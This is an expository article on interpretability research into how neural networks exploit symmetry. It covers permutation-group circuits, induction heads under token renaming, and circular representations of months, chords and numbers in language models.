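### Why characters fit both explanations

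A network that compares cosets will also produce scores that resemble characters. Suppose it scores each candidate c by counting the objects that ab and c send to the same place. With three objects, the correct answer scores 3, the three candidates that differ from it by a swap score 1, and the remaining two score 0. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the characters of the plane.

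This holds for any number of objects. The count is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the trace of its permutation matrix. That matrix splits into the trivial irrep, with trace 1, and the standard irrep, so the standard character is the count minus 1. Stander and colleagues proved a more general connection between coset counts and characters, for subgroups whose cosets involve only one irrep besides the trivial one. The correlation that Chughtai and colleagues measured therefore does not show that the network multiplied matrices. Two different groups can also have the same character table, so characters do not always identify the group.

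Other observations do distinguish the explanations. Most combinations of an irrep's matrix entries are not constant on the cosets of any subgroup, so matrix multiplication alone does not explain the coset pattern. Stander and colleagues also looked for neurons that multiply matrices and found them only for the sign irrep. The output weights of neurons that followed the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons that followed different subgroups of the same type, even though they often shared an irrep.

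The coset explanation also doesn't account for why each neuron concentrates on one irrep. Weights that are constant on cosets can mix several irreps. For instance, the ten-element subgroup of pentagon symmetries involves both 5 × 5 irreps equally, but a neuron that followed this subgroup concentrated on just one of them, and which one depended on the run. Stander and colleagues took this as evidence that irreps are incidental to the computation, but acknowledged that they could not explain the concentration.

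### Corners of a triangle

Wu and colleagues showed that the two patterns fit together. They looked for small sets of points that the matrices of an irrep permute among themselves. For three objects, the corners of an equilateral triangle are such a set. The standard irrep for five objects permutes five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. They recovered a tetrahedron from the weights of networks trained on permutations of four objects, and an icosahedron from the weights of networks trained on the even permutations of five objects.

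The values 1, 0 and −1 in the example above are the positions of the triangle's corners along a fixed direction in the plane. A permutation's matrix moves each corner to a corner, so a weight equal to one corner's new position along that direction takes only three values and is constant on cosets. The weight is also a weighted sum of the matrix entries, so it belongs to a single irrep. Wu and colleagues proved that any weights with both properties must have this form.

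The full circuit has one neuron for each ordered pair of corners, and all of them measure positions along the same direction. For three objects, the nine neurons together subtract from the score of candidate c, apart from a constant, the penalty

Σⱼ ReLU(v(a⁻¹c(j)) − v(b(j))),

where j runs over the starting places and v is the value of a place. Here b(j) is the place to which b sends the object from place j, and a⁻¹c(j) is the place it would have to reach for c to be correct. If c = ab, these places are always the same and the penalty is zero. For any other candidate, some of the differences are not zero. Since they add up to zero, at least one must be positive, so every wrong answer has a penalty. No neuron needs a partner with reversed signs.

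For a = t and b = s, the three ways of scoring compare as follows.

| Candidate c | BCA | Swap first two | Swap last two | Swap outer two | No change | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace in the plane | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Number of matching places | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the triangle penalty | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

All three choose BCA, but the triangle circuit treats the swaps differently because the values 1, 0 and −1 are not interchangeable. In this example, the character explains 80 per cent of the variance in the circuit's scores. We would therefore expect such a circuit's scores to correlate strongly but imperfectly with characters, as in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues.

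The penalty depends only on the permutation a⁻¹cb⁻¹. Changing the inputs rearranges the penalties among the candidates without changing their sizes, so the correct answer's margin over the next-best candidate is the same for every input pair. The circuit is equivariant in both inputs, although the architecture does not require it.

The number of points also explains why networks tend to learn the standard irrep. Its smallest set has five points, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons. The sign-reversed version has matrices of the same size but needs at least ten points and 100 neurons. Wu and colleagues found that the size of an irrep's smallest set is a better predictor of how often networks learn it than the size of its matrices.

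### From an explanation to a guarantee

Both earlier explanations had passed their proponents' own tests, so Wu and colleagues chose a stricter standard. They argued that a good explanation of a network should allow a proof of the network's accuracy that takes less work than checking every input.

The program takes a trained network and a description of its circuits. It builds an idealised network that fits the description exactly and calculates the margin by which the correct answer outscores the others. Because of the equivariance, it only has to do this for one input pair. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin exceeds this limit, the real network must also answer correctly, so the share of such input pairs is a proven lower bound on its accuracy. The bound holds even if the description is wrong, though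 it may then be too low to be useful.

Wu and colleagues applied the program to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

| Method | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 14,400 pairs | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Point-set circuits | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets only | 0% | Not given |

The bounds averaged 50.4 per cent but varied sharply between networks. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent, close to the true value, for 45 of the 100 networks, but it proved nothing useful for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that 45 networks departed from their description. In some, the neurons did not all measure positions along the same direction, and these networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average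 bound was 91.7 per cent.

The description fitted other groups less well. Inspection showed that 48 per cent of the networks for permutations of four objects did not match it, nor did 78 per cent of those for the even permutations of five objects. Wu and colleagues also failed to obtain useful bounds on the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its accuracy.

The zero for cosets shows that the coset explanation leaves out something important, but does not refute it. The explanation specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not how large their sum should be otherwise or exactly what the output weights should be. Turning an informal explanation into a program also requires choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that they may have made some assumptions more pessimistic than necessary.

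All 100 networks, including those that Wu and colleagues could not explain, had neurons with single irreps and coset structure. So showing that a network's weights reflect the group is much easier than showing how the network uses them. Three research teams with complete access to the weights and inputs of essentially the same small network agreed on the first point but reached different conclusions about the second.

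Later experiments give more evidence that the networks need this structure. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, confined the embeddings and output weights of networks trained on permutations of five objects to the 16 dimensions of one 4 × 4 irrep. These networks generalised after a median of 150 training steps, compared with 64,050 for unrestricted networks.

They also confined the embeddings to the sign irrep, which encodes only whether each input is even or odd. That determines whether the answer is even or odd but leaves 60 equally common possibilities, so no network of any design can be right on more than one pair in 60. None of the trained networks exceeded this limit. Jeong and colleagues proved similar limits for other non-commutative operations, such as aba⁻¹ and a⁻¹b⁻¹ab. For a⁻¹b⁻¹ab the limit can be 100 per cent even when the irrep cannot distinguish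 a from az, because replacing a with az does not change the result if z commutes with every element of the group.

These experiments do not settle which algorithm the networks use. Multiplying the standard irrep's matrices, comparing where objects move, and measuring the corners of a point set can all be done within the same 16 dimensions.

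## Relabelling tokens: tasks that ignore which symbol is which

In some tasks, the rule does not depend on which symbol is which. One example is to repeat whatever followed the current token the last time it appeared. After "a b c d a", the answer is b. If we swap a with u and b with v, the sequence becomes "u v c d u" and the answer becomes v. Renaming the input renames the answer in the same way, so the task is equivariant under every permutation of its vocabulary.

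Transformers typically solve this task with an induction head, which consists of two attention heads in different layers. The first head attends to the preceding token, so at b it stores a copy of a. At the final a, the second head attends to a position with a stored copy of a and outputs the token there, b. Neither step depends on which tokens a and b are.

We can test a network for this symmetry by giving it symbols that never occurred in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) describes tasks of this kind, such as distinguishing pairs of equal symbols (AA, BB) from pairs of different ones (AB, BC). Such tests examine only a network's answers, but the symmetry also restricts its weights.

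### Counting the free numbers

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, a, b, c and d, each entering as a one-hot vector. The query-key matrix M then has 16 entries, and the entry M(x, y) is the score with which token x attends to token y. If no renaming π changes the scores, then

M(π(x), π(y)) = M(x, y).

Two entries must therefore be equal whenever some renaming turns one pair of tokens into the other. Exchanging a and b turns (a, a) into (b, b), so all the diagonal entries are equal. Some renaming also turns (a, b) into any other pair of different tokens, so all the off-diagonal entries are equal. This leaves two free numbers, the value on the diagonal and the value off it.

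*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a vocabulary of any size. With 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries but only two free numbers. These are the same two numbers that described a linear layer commuting with all permutations.

Now suppose that the tokens come in fixed pairs, a with b and c with d, like "salt" and "pepper". A renaming must now keep partners together. It can exchange a with b, exchange c with d, or exchange one pair with the other. None of these turns (a, b) into (a, c), so a third number appears, for "partner". If the three numbers are 4 for "same token", 2 for "partner" and 1 for "any token", the rows of M are

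(5, 3, 1, 1), (3, 5, 1, 1), (1, 1, 5, 3), (1, 1, 3, 5).

Pairs can also have a direction, as when "Alan" comes before "Turing". Then the only renaming left, besides leaving every token unchanged, swaps the two pairs while keeping the order within each. In each case, the number of free entries equals the number of orbits of the renamings on the 16 ordered pairs of tokens.

| Renamings allowed | How many | Free numbers in M |
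|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 2 |
| Those that keep partners together | 8 | 3 |
| Those that also keep the order within pairs | 2 | 8 |
| Only "no change" | 1 | 16 |

The "any token" number has no effect on attention because it adds the same amount to every candidate's score, and the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. When every renaming is allowed, a head that compares tokens can therefore only favour or avoid tokens identical to the one it is attending from.

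The same reasoning rules out the circular embeddings seen in modular addition. If all tokens are interchangeable, every two embeddings must be equally far apart, whereas neighbours on a circle are closer than points on opposite sides. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on group operations in which each symbol's meaning changed from one sequence to the next. The networks reached near-perfect accuracy and handled groups they had not seen in training. They used methods that do not require a symbol to have a fixed position in embedding space. They copied answers from earlier equations, recognised the identity element, and ruled out wrong answers by tracking which symbols belonged to the group.

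### Identity blocks in trained weights

D'Angelo and colleagues looked for this structure in transformers trained on sequences of five different tokens. Each sequence had its own random table, which set the probabilities for the next token based on the previous two. The network had to estimate these probabilities from what had followed similar pairs earlier in the sequence. The random tables favoured no token over another, so renaming the tokens left the statistics of the data unchanged.

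They proved that gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, preserves this symmetry if the starting weights have it, for example if they are all zero. Renaming the tokens in the data has the same effect on the loss as a matching rearrangement of the weights. The renamed data are as likely as the original data, so the rearrangement does not change the average loss. If the rearrangement leaves the weights unchanged, it also leaves the gradient unchanged, so a step along the gradient preserves the symmetry.

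In their two-layer network, the first layer gives each position a copy of the two preceding tokens. The second layer then uses a 15 × 15 matrix to compare the three tokens now held at one position with the three at another. This matrix consists of nine 5 × 5 blocks, and the symmetry leaves two free numbers in each, so 18 numbers determine all 225 entries. Nine of these are "any token" numbers, which the softmax cancels.

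The symmetry does not determine the other nine. In the trained networks, two blocks stood out, and both resembled multiples of the identity matrix. One compared the current token with the token before each candidate answer, and the other made the same comparison one place further back. The first of these was larger when the data made the most recent token more informative. The second layer could learn any matrix, although in some networks the first layer started with copying heads.

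### A small space that training does not leave

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the argument to memorised pairs and to a broad class that they call block-list tasks. The input is a list of short blocks of tokens, and the network must supply the next token of the last block. Three examples are:

| Task | Input | Answer |
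|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | [a b] [c d] [a] | b |
| Two-hop induction | [b c] [a b] [a] | c |
| In-context n-grams | [a b c] [a d e] [a b] | c |

In two-hop induction, the network has to find that b follows a and then that c follows b.

A relation lists the fixed pairs of tokens, if there are any. The allowed renamings are the automorphisms of this relation, the permutations that map partners to partners. Sixteen tokens in eight pairs have 10,321,920 automorphisms, which leave the same three free numbers as before.

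The tasks also have a symmetry of position. Each block has a random offset, as if an unknown amount of irrelevant text separated it from the others. Shifting all positions by the same amount does not change the statistics of the data, so only distances within a block are informative. The networks encode positions with sines and cosines, so moving back one position rotates the encoding.

Musat and colleagues derived a short list of basis matrices from the two symmetries. Each corresponds to one simple action of an attention head:

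| Basis matrix | What the head looks for |
|---|---|
| I⁽ᵗ⁾ | The same token |
| C | The token's partner |
| I⁽ᵖ⁾ | The same position |
| M, M², … | One position back, two positions back, and so on |

With blocks of two tokens, a first-layer head has four basis matrices. A second-layer head has 4 × 4 = 16, because both its query and its keys can also use what the first head retrieved. The output layer has eight. A network with two layers and one head per layer therefore has 28 coordinates, compared with about 50,000 learnable parameters.

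In their main theorem, Musat and colleagues prove that if a network's weight matrices are all combinations of these basis matrices, the gradient averaged over all possible data is also such a combination, so gradient descent on this average keeps the weight matrices in this form. Their proof uses the fact that renaming the tokens and shifting the positions rotates the network's inputs. The basis matrices commute with these rotations, so the attention scores and the loss stay the same. Since the transformed data are as likely as the original data, the average gradient must commute with the rotations too. Together with some properties of the sines and cosines, this implies that the average gradient is a combination of the basis matrices.

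The theorem applies to networks that start inside the space, but ordinary random starting weights lie outside it. Musat and colleagues acknowledge that they have only experiments, not a proof, to show that training moves other networks towards the space. In related work, *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer that classifies from examples in its input with a version in which random permutations constantly rearrange the features and labels. The second network had visibly more structured weights, but the two made closely matching predictions. An ordinary network may therefore use a symmetric method even if its weights do not look symmetric.

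The theorem also relies on a simplified architecture. The networks have only attention layers, one trainable matrix replaces each head's separate query and key weights, and the matrices that determine what a head passes on are fixed. The theorem also assumes that the token embeddings are mutually orthogonal and sum to zero, which removes the "any token" matrix. Nonzero orthogonal vectors cannot sum to zero, but a large vocabulary can nearly meet both conditions. Subtracting the average from 16 one-hot vectors makes them sum to zero and leaves a cosine of only −1/15 between any two. With such embeddings, the space is only approximately closed under training.

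Musat and colleagues also argue that the result extends to transformers with feed-forward layers. Their argument holds only if the nonlinear function commutes with rotations of the position encoding. A ReLU does not commute even with a quarter turn, so the extension is doubtful.

### Copying and memorising

Memorised associations break the full renaming symmetry. A network that has learned to continue "Alan" with "Turing" treats "Turing" differently from "Baker", even if the two names play the same role in the current text. Only renamings that preserve the memorised pairs remain symmetries, and the coefficient of C can now differ from zero. In the 4 × 4 example above, exchanging b and c changes M because the "partner" number is 2. If it were zero, every renaming would leave M unchanged, so its size measures how strongly the memorised pairs break the symmetry.

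Directed pairs break the symmetry further and add more coordinates. "Partner" splits into one number for going from the first token to the second and another for going back. "Same token" splits into separate numbers for first tokens, second tokens and tokens without a partner. We can find such a break only if we already know the pairs, because they define the matrices.

Musat and colleagues studied the competition between copying and memorising in the two-layer network with 28 coordinates. Its vocabulary had 16 common tokens, which formed fixed pairs, and 64 rare tokens. The rare tokens received new embeddings again and again, so the network could not memorise anything about them. Each input contained four pairs and a query. During 250 training steps, only four coordinates grew appreciably:

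- α: the first head attends to the previous position.
- β: the second head looks for a position where the first head stored the current token.
- γ: the output layer copies the token that the second head retrieved.
- δ: the output layer names the current token's memorised partner.

The first three form an induction head, and δ uses the matrix C. To check these roles, Musat and colleagues removed all but selected coordinates. They then tested copying on rare tokens only, and memory on common tokens whose partner did not appear in the input.

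| Coordinates kept | Copying accuracy | Memory accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 77% | 22% |
| α, β, γ, δ | 76% | 14% |
| α, β, γ | 75% | 10% |
| δ | 1% | 99% |
| α, β | 0% | 6% |
| α, γ | 5% | 0% |
| β, γ | 3% | 0% |

Copying needs all three parts of the induction head. The memory scores also show that the network had stored the pairs almost perfectly, although its output rarely matched them. Accuracy was 99 per cent with δ alone but fell to 14 per cent when the induction head was added, presumably because the head retrieved some other token from the input.

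When Musat and colleagues trained only these four coordinates, the network learned in much the same way. An earlier paper with Musat as first author, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), reports a similar result with 19 coordinates. Three of them formed the induction head, and training only those three made it emerge slightly faster.

Memorising can delay copying. The coordinate δ grows first, because it can answer every query about a memorised pair on its own. Those queries then have almost no loss left and stop contributing to the induction head's gradient. Musat and colleagues proved that this reduces the gradient to a fraction

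r + (1 − r)v

of its former size, where r is the share of queries with rare tokens and v is the share of common-token queries whose answer is not the usual partner. If r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, for example, the fraction is 0.28. The formula holds in the limit of a very strong δ and a large vocabulary. In the training run described above, nine out of ten tokens were rare, so the fraction was at least 0.9 and the predicted delay slight.

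By contrast, repeating the relevant pair b times in a long input makes the induction head's gradient about b times as large. Both results match earlier findings that rare tokens, varying associations and repetition within a text help networks learn to copy from context.

Even without memorised pairs, the symmetry does not determine which circuit the network learns. A network with three layers can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues trained such a network, with about 200,000 parameters, from several thousand random starting points. They varied only the initial strengths of two matching steps, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3. In parts of the range, a small change in these strengths changed which circuit the network learned.

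The circuit that started strongest did not always win. The head in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong matching step in layer 2, even though it does not use that step. Musat and colleagues suggest that the two heads that use layer 1 help each other, while the head in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. They confined these networks to seven coordinates throughout training, so unrestricted networks might behave differently.

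### Detecting which circuit a network has learned

The coordinates also allow an automatic search for circuits. Musat and colleagues trained two five-layer transformers, each with about 32 million parameters, on two-hop induction. They first replaced each network's weights with the closest combination of basis matrices, which has 1,428 coordinates. The search then repeatedly removed the coordinate whose removal did the least harm, and stopped when removing any other would have raised the loss above a set limit.

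| What remains | Accuracy, first network | Accuracy, second network |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| All 1,428 coordinates | 95.3% | 90.6% |
| The circuit found by the search | 92.2% (7 coordinates) | 84.4% (5 coordinates) |
| Its four standard steps | 59.4% | 71.9% |

The four standard steps are attending to the previous token, two lookups and reading out the answer. The first network used layers 1, 3 and 4 for the attention steps, and the second used layers 1, 2 and 3. In the second lookup, the first network compared the positions of retrieved tokens, while the second network compared the tokens themselves.

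The search also kept three additional coordinates in the first network and one in the second. Musat and colleagues call the contribution of these coordinates marginal in their main text, but report in their appendix that the first network's accuracy falls from 92.2 to 59.4 per cent without them. Someone who looked only for the textbook induction circuit would have missed much of what made the first network accurate.

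Reducing 32 million parameters to 1,428 coordinates did not lower the accuracy of either network. This is the best evidence in the paper that the useful part of trained weights ends up inside the symmetric space. But it comes from only two networks, and Musat and colleagues do not report how often the search succeeds on a larger sample. They also built the coordinates from the task and its symmetries, which they knew in advance.

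## Symmetries of natural data in language and image models

Language models represent months on a circle without being trained to add them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for months and weekdays in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which were trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Karkada and colleagues trace these circles to a symmetry of the text itself.

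### From word counts to a circle

Their theory concerns word embeddings, the vectors that simple models such as word2vec assign to words. These models learn only from how often two words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their overall frequencies. The embeddings then depend on the matrix with entries

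Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is zero if the two words appear together as often as they would by chance. If they appear together twice as often as that, the entry is 0.67, which is close to the natural logarithm of 2.

Training fits embeddings whose inner products match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The best solution uses the leading eigenvectors of M, the vectors that M scales by the largest factors without changing their direction. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, supplies one coordinate of every word's embedding.

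Now suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same entry as November and December. The months' part of M is then circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves of single frequencies. Apart from a common factor, month x has the embedding

(√λ₁ cos(2πx/12), √λ₁ sin(2πx/12), √λ₂ cos(4πx/12), √λ₂ sin(4πx/12), …),

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues. The first two coordinates form a circle.

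The four seasons make a smaller example. Let a season's entry be 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0.2 with the opposite one. The eigenvalues are 2.2 for the constant wave, 0.8 for the cosine and sine of frequency 1, and 0.2 for frequency 2. Without the constant coordinate, which is the same for every season, the embeddings are:

| Season | Cosine, frequency 1 | Sine, frequency 1 | Frequency 2 |
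|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.63 | −0.22 |
| Autumn | −0.63 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Winter | 0 | −0.63 | −0.22 |

The third coordinate alternately raises and lowers the points around the circle, bending it into a saddle. Researchers have seen the same shape in representations of the months and compare it to a Pringle crisp. The constant coordinate adds 0.55 to every inner product, so the inner product of spring and autumn is −0.40 + 0.05 + 0.55 = 0.20, as required.

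The circle dominates when the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. Karkada and colleagues found that the months' entries fall off roughly exponentially with the interval, counted around the year. For that shape, the height of the wave with frequency n is proportional to

1 / √(1 + π²σ²n²),

where σ measures how slowly the association fades. Higher frequencies therefore always have smaller waves, and a plot of the two main directions shows a circle.

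They tested this on 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia. The part of the matrix for the months was nearly circulant, and the embeddings followed the predicted curve. So did the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters. The main irregularity was May, which is also a common verb. Its representation in Gemma was out of place when the input was the word alone, but when the word followed "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer.

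The theory also covers sequences that do not wrap around, such as the years 1700 to 2020, which form an open curve. The waves that make up this curve have fractional frequencies because the first and last years have neighbours on only one side. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve had kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about those years break the symmetry. The embeddings of American states varied in slow waves across the map.

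Some regularities in Gemma's activations reflected how text is split into tokens rather than time or place. Each digit is a separate token, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 produced similar activations. For US states, the strongest direction in the activations separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

The proofs apply only to word embeddings, so the evidence for large language models is that the predictions match the measurements. The simplest version of the theory assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues say this is why they predicted the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes.

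### Removing the months' own counts

The circle does not come only from months that appear together. Karkada and colleagues set every matrix entry for a pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together no more often than chance. Their abstract describes this as removing every sentence that contains two months, but they edited the matrix, not the text. With 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted entries.

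Other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a favourite time of year tᵢ and letting its frequency vary with the time t:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is largest at zero. Averaged over the year, the association between two words depends only on the difference between their favourite times. The whole block of seasonal words is therefore circulant, with the months as a small part of it.

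The eigenvalues of the leading waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 144 entries, so with enough such words it hardly changes the leading waves. In the simplified theory, the circle also depends on the embeddings having fewer dimensions than there are words. Embeddings with one dimension per word would reproduce every entry of M, including the artificial zeros, and the circle would be lost. With fewer dimensions, they retain the strong patterns that many words share.

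A further test supports this account. When the months' own counts were missing, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. The symmetry is therefore a property of the time of year, which influences much of the vocabulary, and not just of the twelve month names.

### Projecting a matrix onto its symmetric part

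Storan and colleagues extended the theory from cycles to other groups. Suppose that for any two words in a family, exactly one transformation in the group turns the first into the second. We can then pick a starting word and match every word with the transformation that turns the starting word into it. If M is invariant under the group, so that M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y), the entry for the words matched with g and h depends only on g⁻¹h. For the months, g⁻¹h is the interval between the two months. The coordinates of the embeddings are then matrix entries of the group's irreps, each scaled by an amount that depends on the text.

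Real counts are never perfectly symmetric, so one needs to measure how close they come. Storan and colleagues replace each entry of M by the average of all entries that the group would make equal:

(ΠM)(x, y) = average of M(g·x, g·y) over all g in the group.

The result ΠM is the invariant part of M, and the test is how much of the variance in M it explains.

In the seasons example, suppose the measured entries are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 for the four neighbouring pairs, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the two opposite pairs. Projection replaces each entry with the average for its group, which is 0.5 for neighbouring pairs and 0.2 for opposite pairs. If each season's entry with itself is 1, the invariant part explains 92 per cent of the variance.

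A high score alone is weak evidence of symmetry. A group containing only "no change" always scores 100 per cent because it leaves the matrix as it is, and enlarging a group can never raise the score. A convincing result needs a large group, few free numbers and a much lower score when the labels are shuffled.

For the months, Storan and colleagues used a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia and kept "may" only where the neighbouring words suggested a date. The average for each interval explained 87 per cent of the variance. After rotating the prediction to fit, they compared each month's predicted and measured positions in the first two circular planes. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels. The symmetry was imperfect: the two eigenvalues of frequency 1, which should be equal, were 2.17 and 1.59.

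Their second example is a non-commutative group acting on the twelve major and twelve minor triads, the basic three-note chords of Western music. Transposition moves all the notes up or down by the same amount. Inversion mirrors the notes, which turns major chords into minor ones and vice versa. Together these operations make up the group, which has 24 elements and the same structure as the rotations and reflections of a regular twelve-sided polygon.

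Storan and colleagues counted which chords occur close together in 371 chorales by Bach:

| Assumed symmetry | Free numbers in M | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100% |
| Transposition | 26 | 83.0% |
| Transposition and inversion | 19 | 82.2% |

Adding inversion removes seven free parameters but lowers the percentage explained by less than one point. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near 82.2 per cent, and treating the chords as a single cycle of 24 explained only 69.9 per cent.

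The strongest irrep has frequency 5, so each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns a chord by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore next to each other. This arrangement is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to describe harmony. The major and minor chords form two interleaved circles of the same size.

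The measured positions matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98, against 0.40 for shuffled labels. The two are not fully independent, because the prediction uses averages from the same matrix as the measured positions, and the shape follows once that matrix is nearly invariant. A more informative test used separate chorales. With the symmetry imposed, embeddings predicted from twelve chorales matched those of unseen chorales with a cosine of 0.89. Matching this with the raw counts took about 50 chorales. The same circles appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with a cosine of 0.91.

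### The weaker case of the stars

Storan and colleagues also applied the theory to the night sky. In *Sky Sphere Representation in Language Models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) had found that large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, it is invariant under all rotations. The waves are then spherical harmonics, the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three harmonics of degree 1 are an object's coordinates in space, so they produce the sphere. The theory also predicts five harmonics of degree 2, and others of higher degrees.

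Five of the seven models had harmonics in this order. For comparison, Storan and colleagues built word embeddings from four astronomy books totaling 131,000 words.

| Source | Degree 1 | Degree 1, shuffled | Degree 2 | Degree 2, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The symmetry is rougher here than for months or chords. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the angle between two objects explained about half of the variance in their similarity. The books fit worse still, and the way they were chosen favoured the theory. Storan and colleagues began with 24 books and kept the four in which objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the text. The 17-million-word Wikipedia sample did not show this tendency.

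They attribute the books' poor fit to their short length. In simulations that assumed perfect symmetry, texts as short as these books typically scored about the same as the books did, and matching the model's score took 32 to 64 times as much text. A large model may well have been trained on that much text about stargazing. But the books are only a stand-in for its training data, and a model could also learn positions from star catalogues, so the origin of the sphere is less certain than that of the circle of months.

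### Changing a point on the circle

A shape that comes from text statistics might play no part in what a model does. Engels and colleagues tested this with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The models' scores were:

| Model | Months, out of 144 | Weekdays, out of 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 143 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B | 125 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 8 |

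Random guessing would give about 12 and 7, so GPT-2 cannot do the arithmetic even though it has the circles. The circles must come from something else, and the statistics of text are the obvious candidate.

In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues changed the activations at the token for the day or month. They found a plane in which the days formed a circle, moved the point for one day to the position of another, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a question about the other day. When they tried points throughout the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. These two models therefore use the circle to tell which day or month a question is about.

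Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents continuous time. The phrase "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found little support. Naming a time of day moved a point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

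They then had the model continue sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday's point halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the weekday circle made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model thus represents the time of day almost entirely outside that plane.

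When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle, so these sentences did not fill the gaps between the days either. In early layers, moving a point steadily around the circle also had an uneven effect, small near each day and large in between. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states, but they acknowledge that a small response does not always mark a natural state. The model's outputs for the names of weekdays also account for part of the uneven effect.

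Their finding fits the theory of text statistics, in which the symmetry of the week consists of seven shifts. That symmetry requires seven evenly arranged points but does not determine whether anything lies between them.

### Numbers and the decimal system

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that the number embeddings of language models also contain strong waves, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave of period 10 gives 7, 17 and 27 the same value, so it represents the last digit.

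In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark combined such waves with a straight line. They modelled the activation for the number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. With a single period this would be a helix, which winds around a circle while moving along a line, and they use the same name for the version with four periods.

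To test whether the helix contains what a model needs, the researchers gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a problem with the wrong first number. They then inserted the fitted activation for the right number and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. For comparison, they repeated the test with the full activation, its leading principal components (the directions of greatest variation) and a polynomial fit.

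| Problem | Full activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix preserves most of what the model uses for addition and subtraction. It does worse than the principal components on multiplication and division, so the activations must contain other useful structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the model adds by turning the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as the Clock algorithm does. At some layers, the helix for a + b described the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

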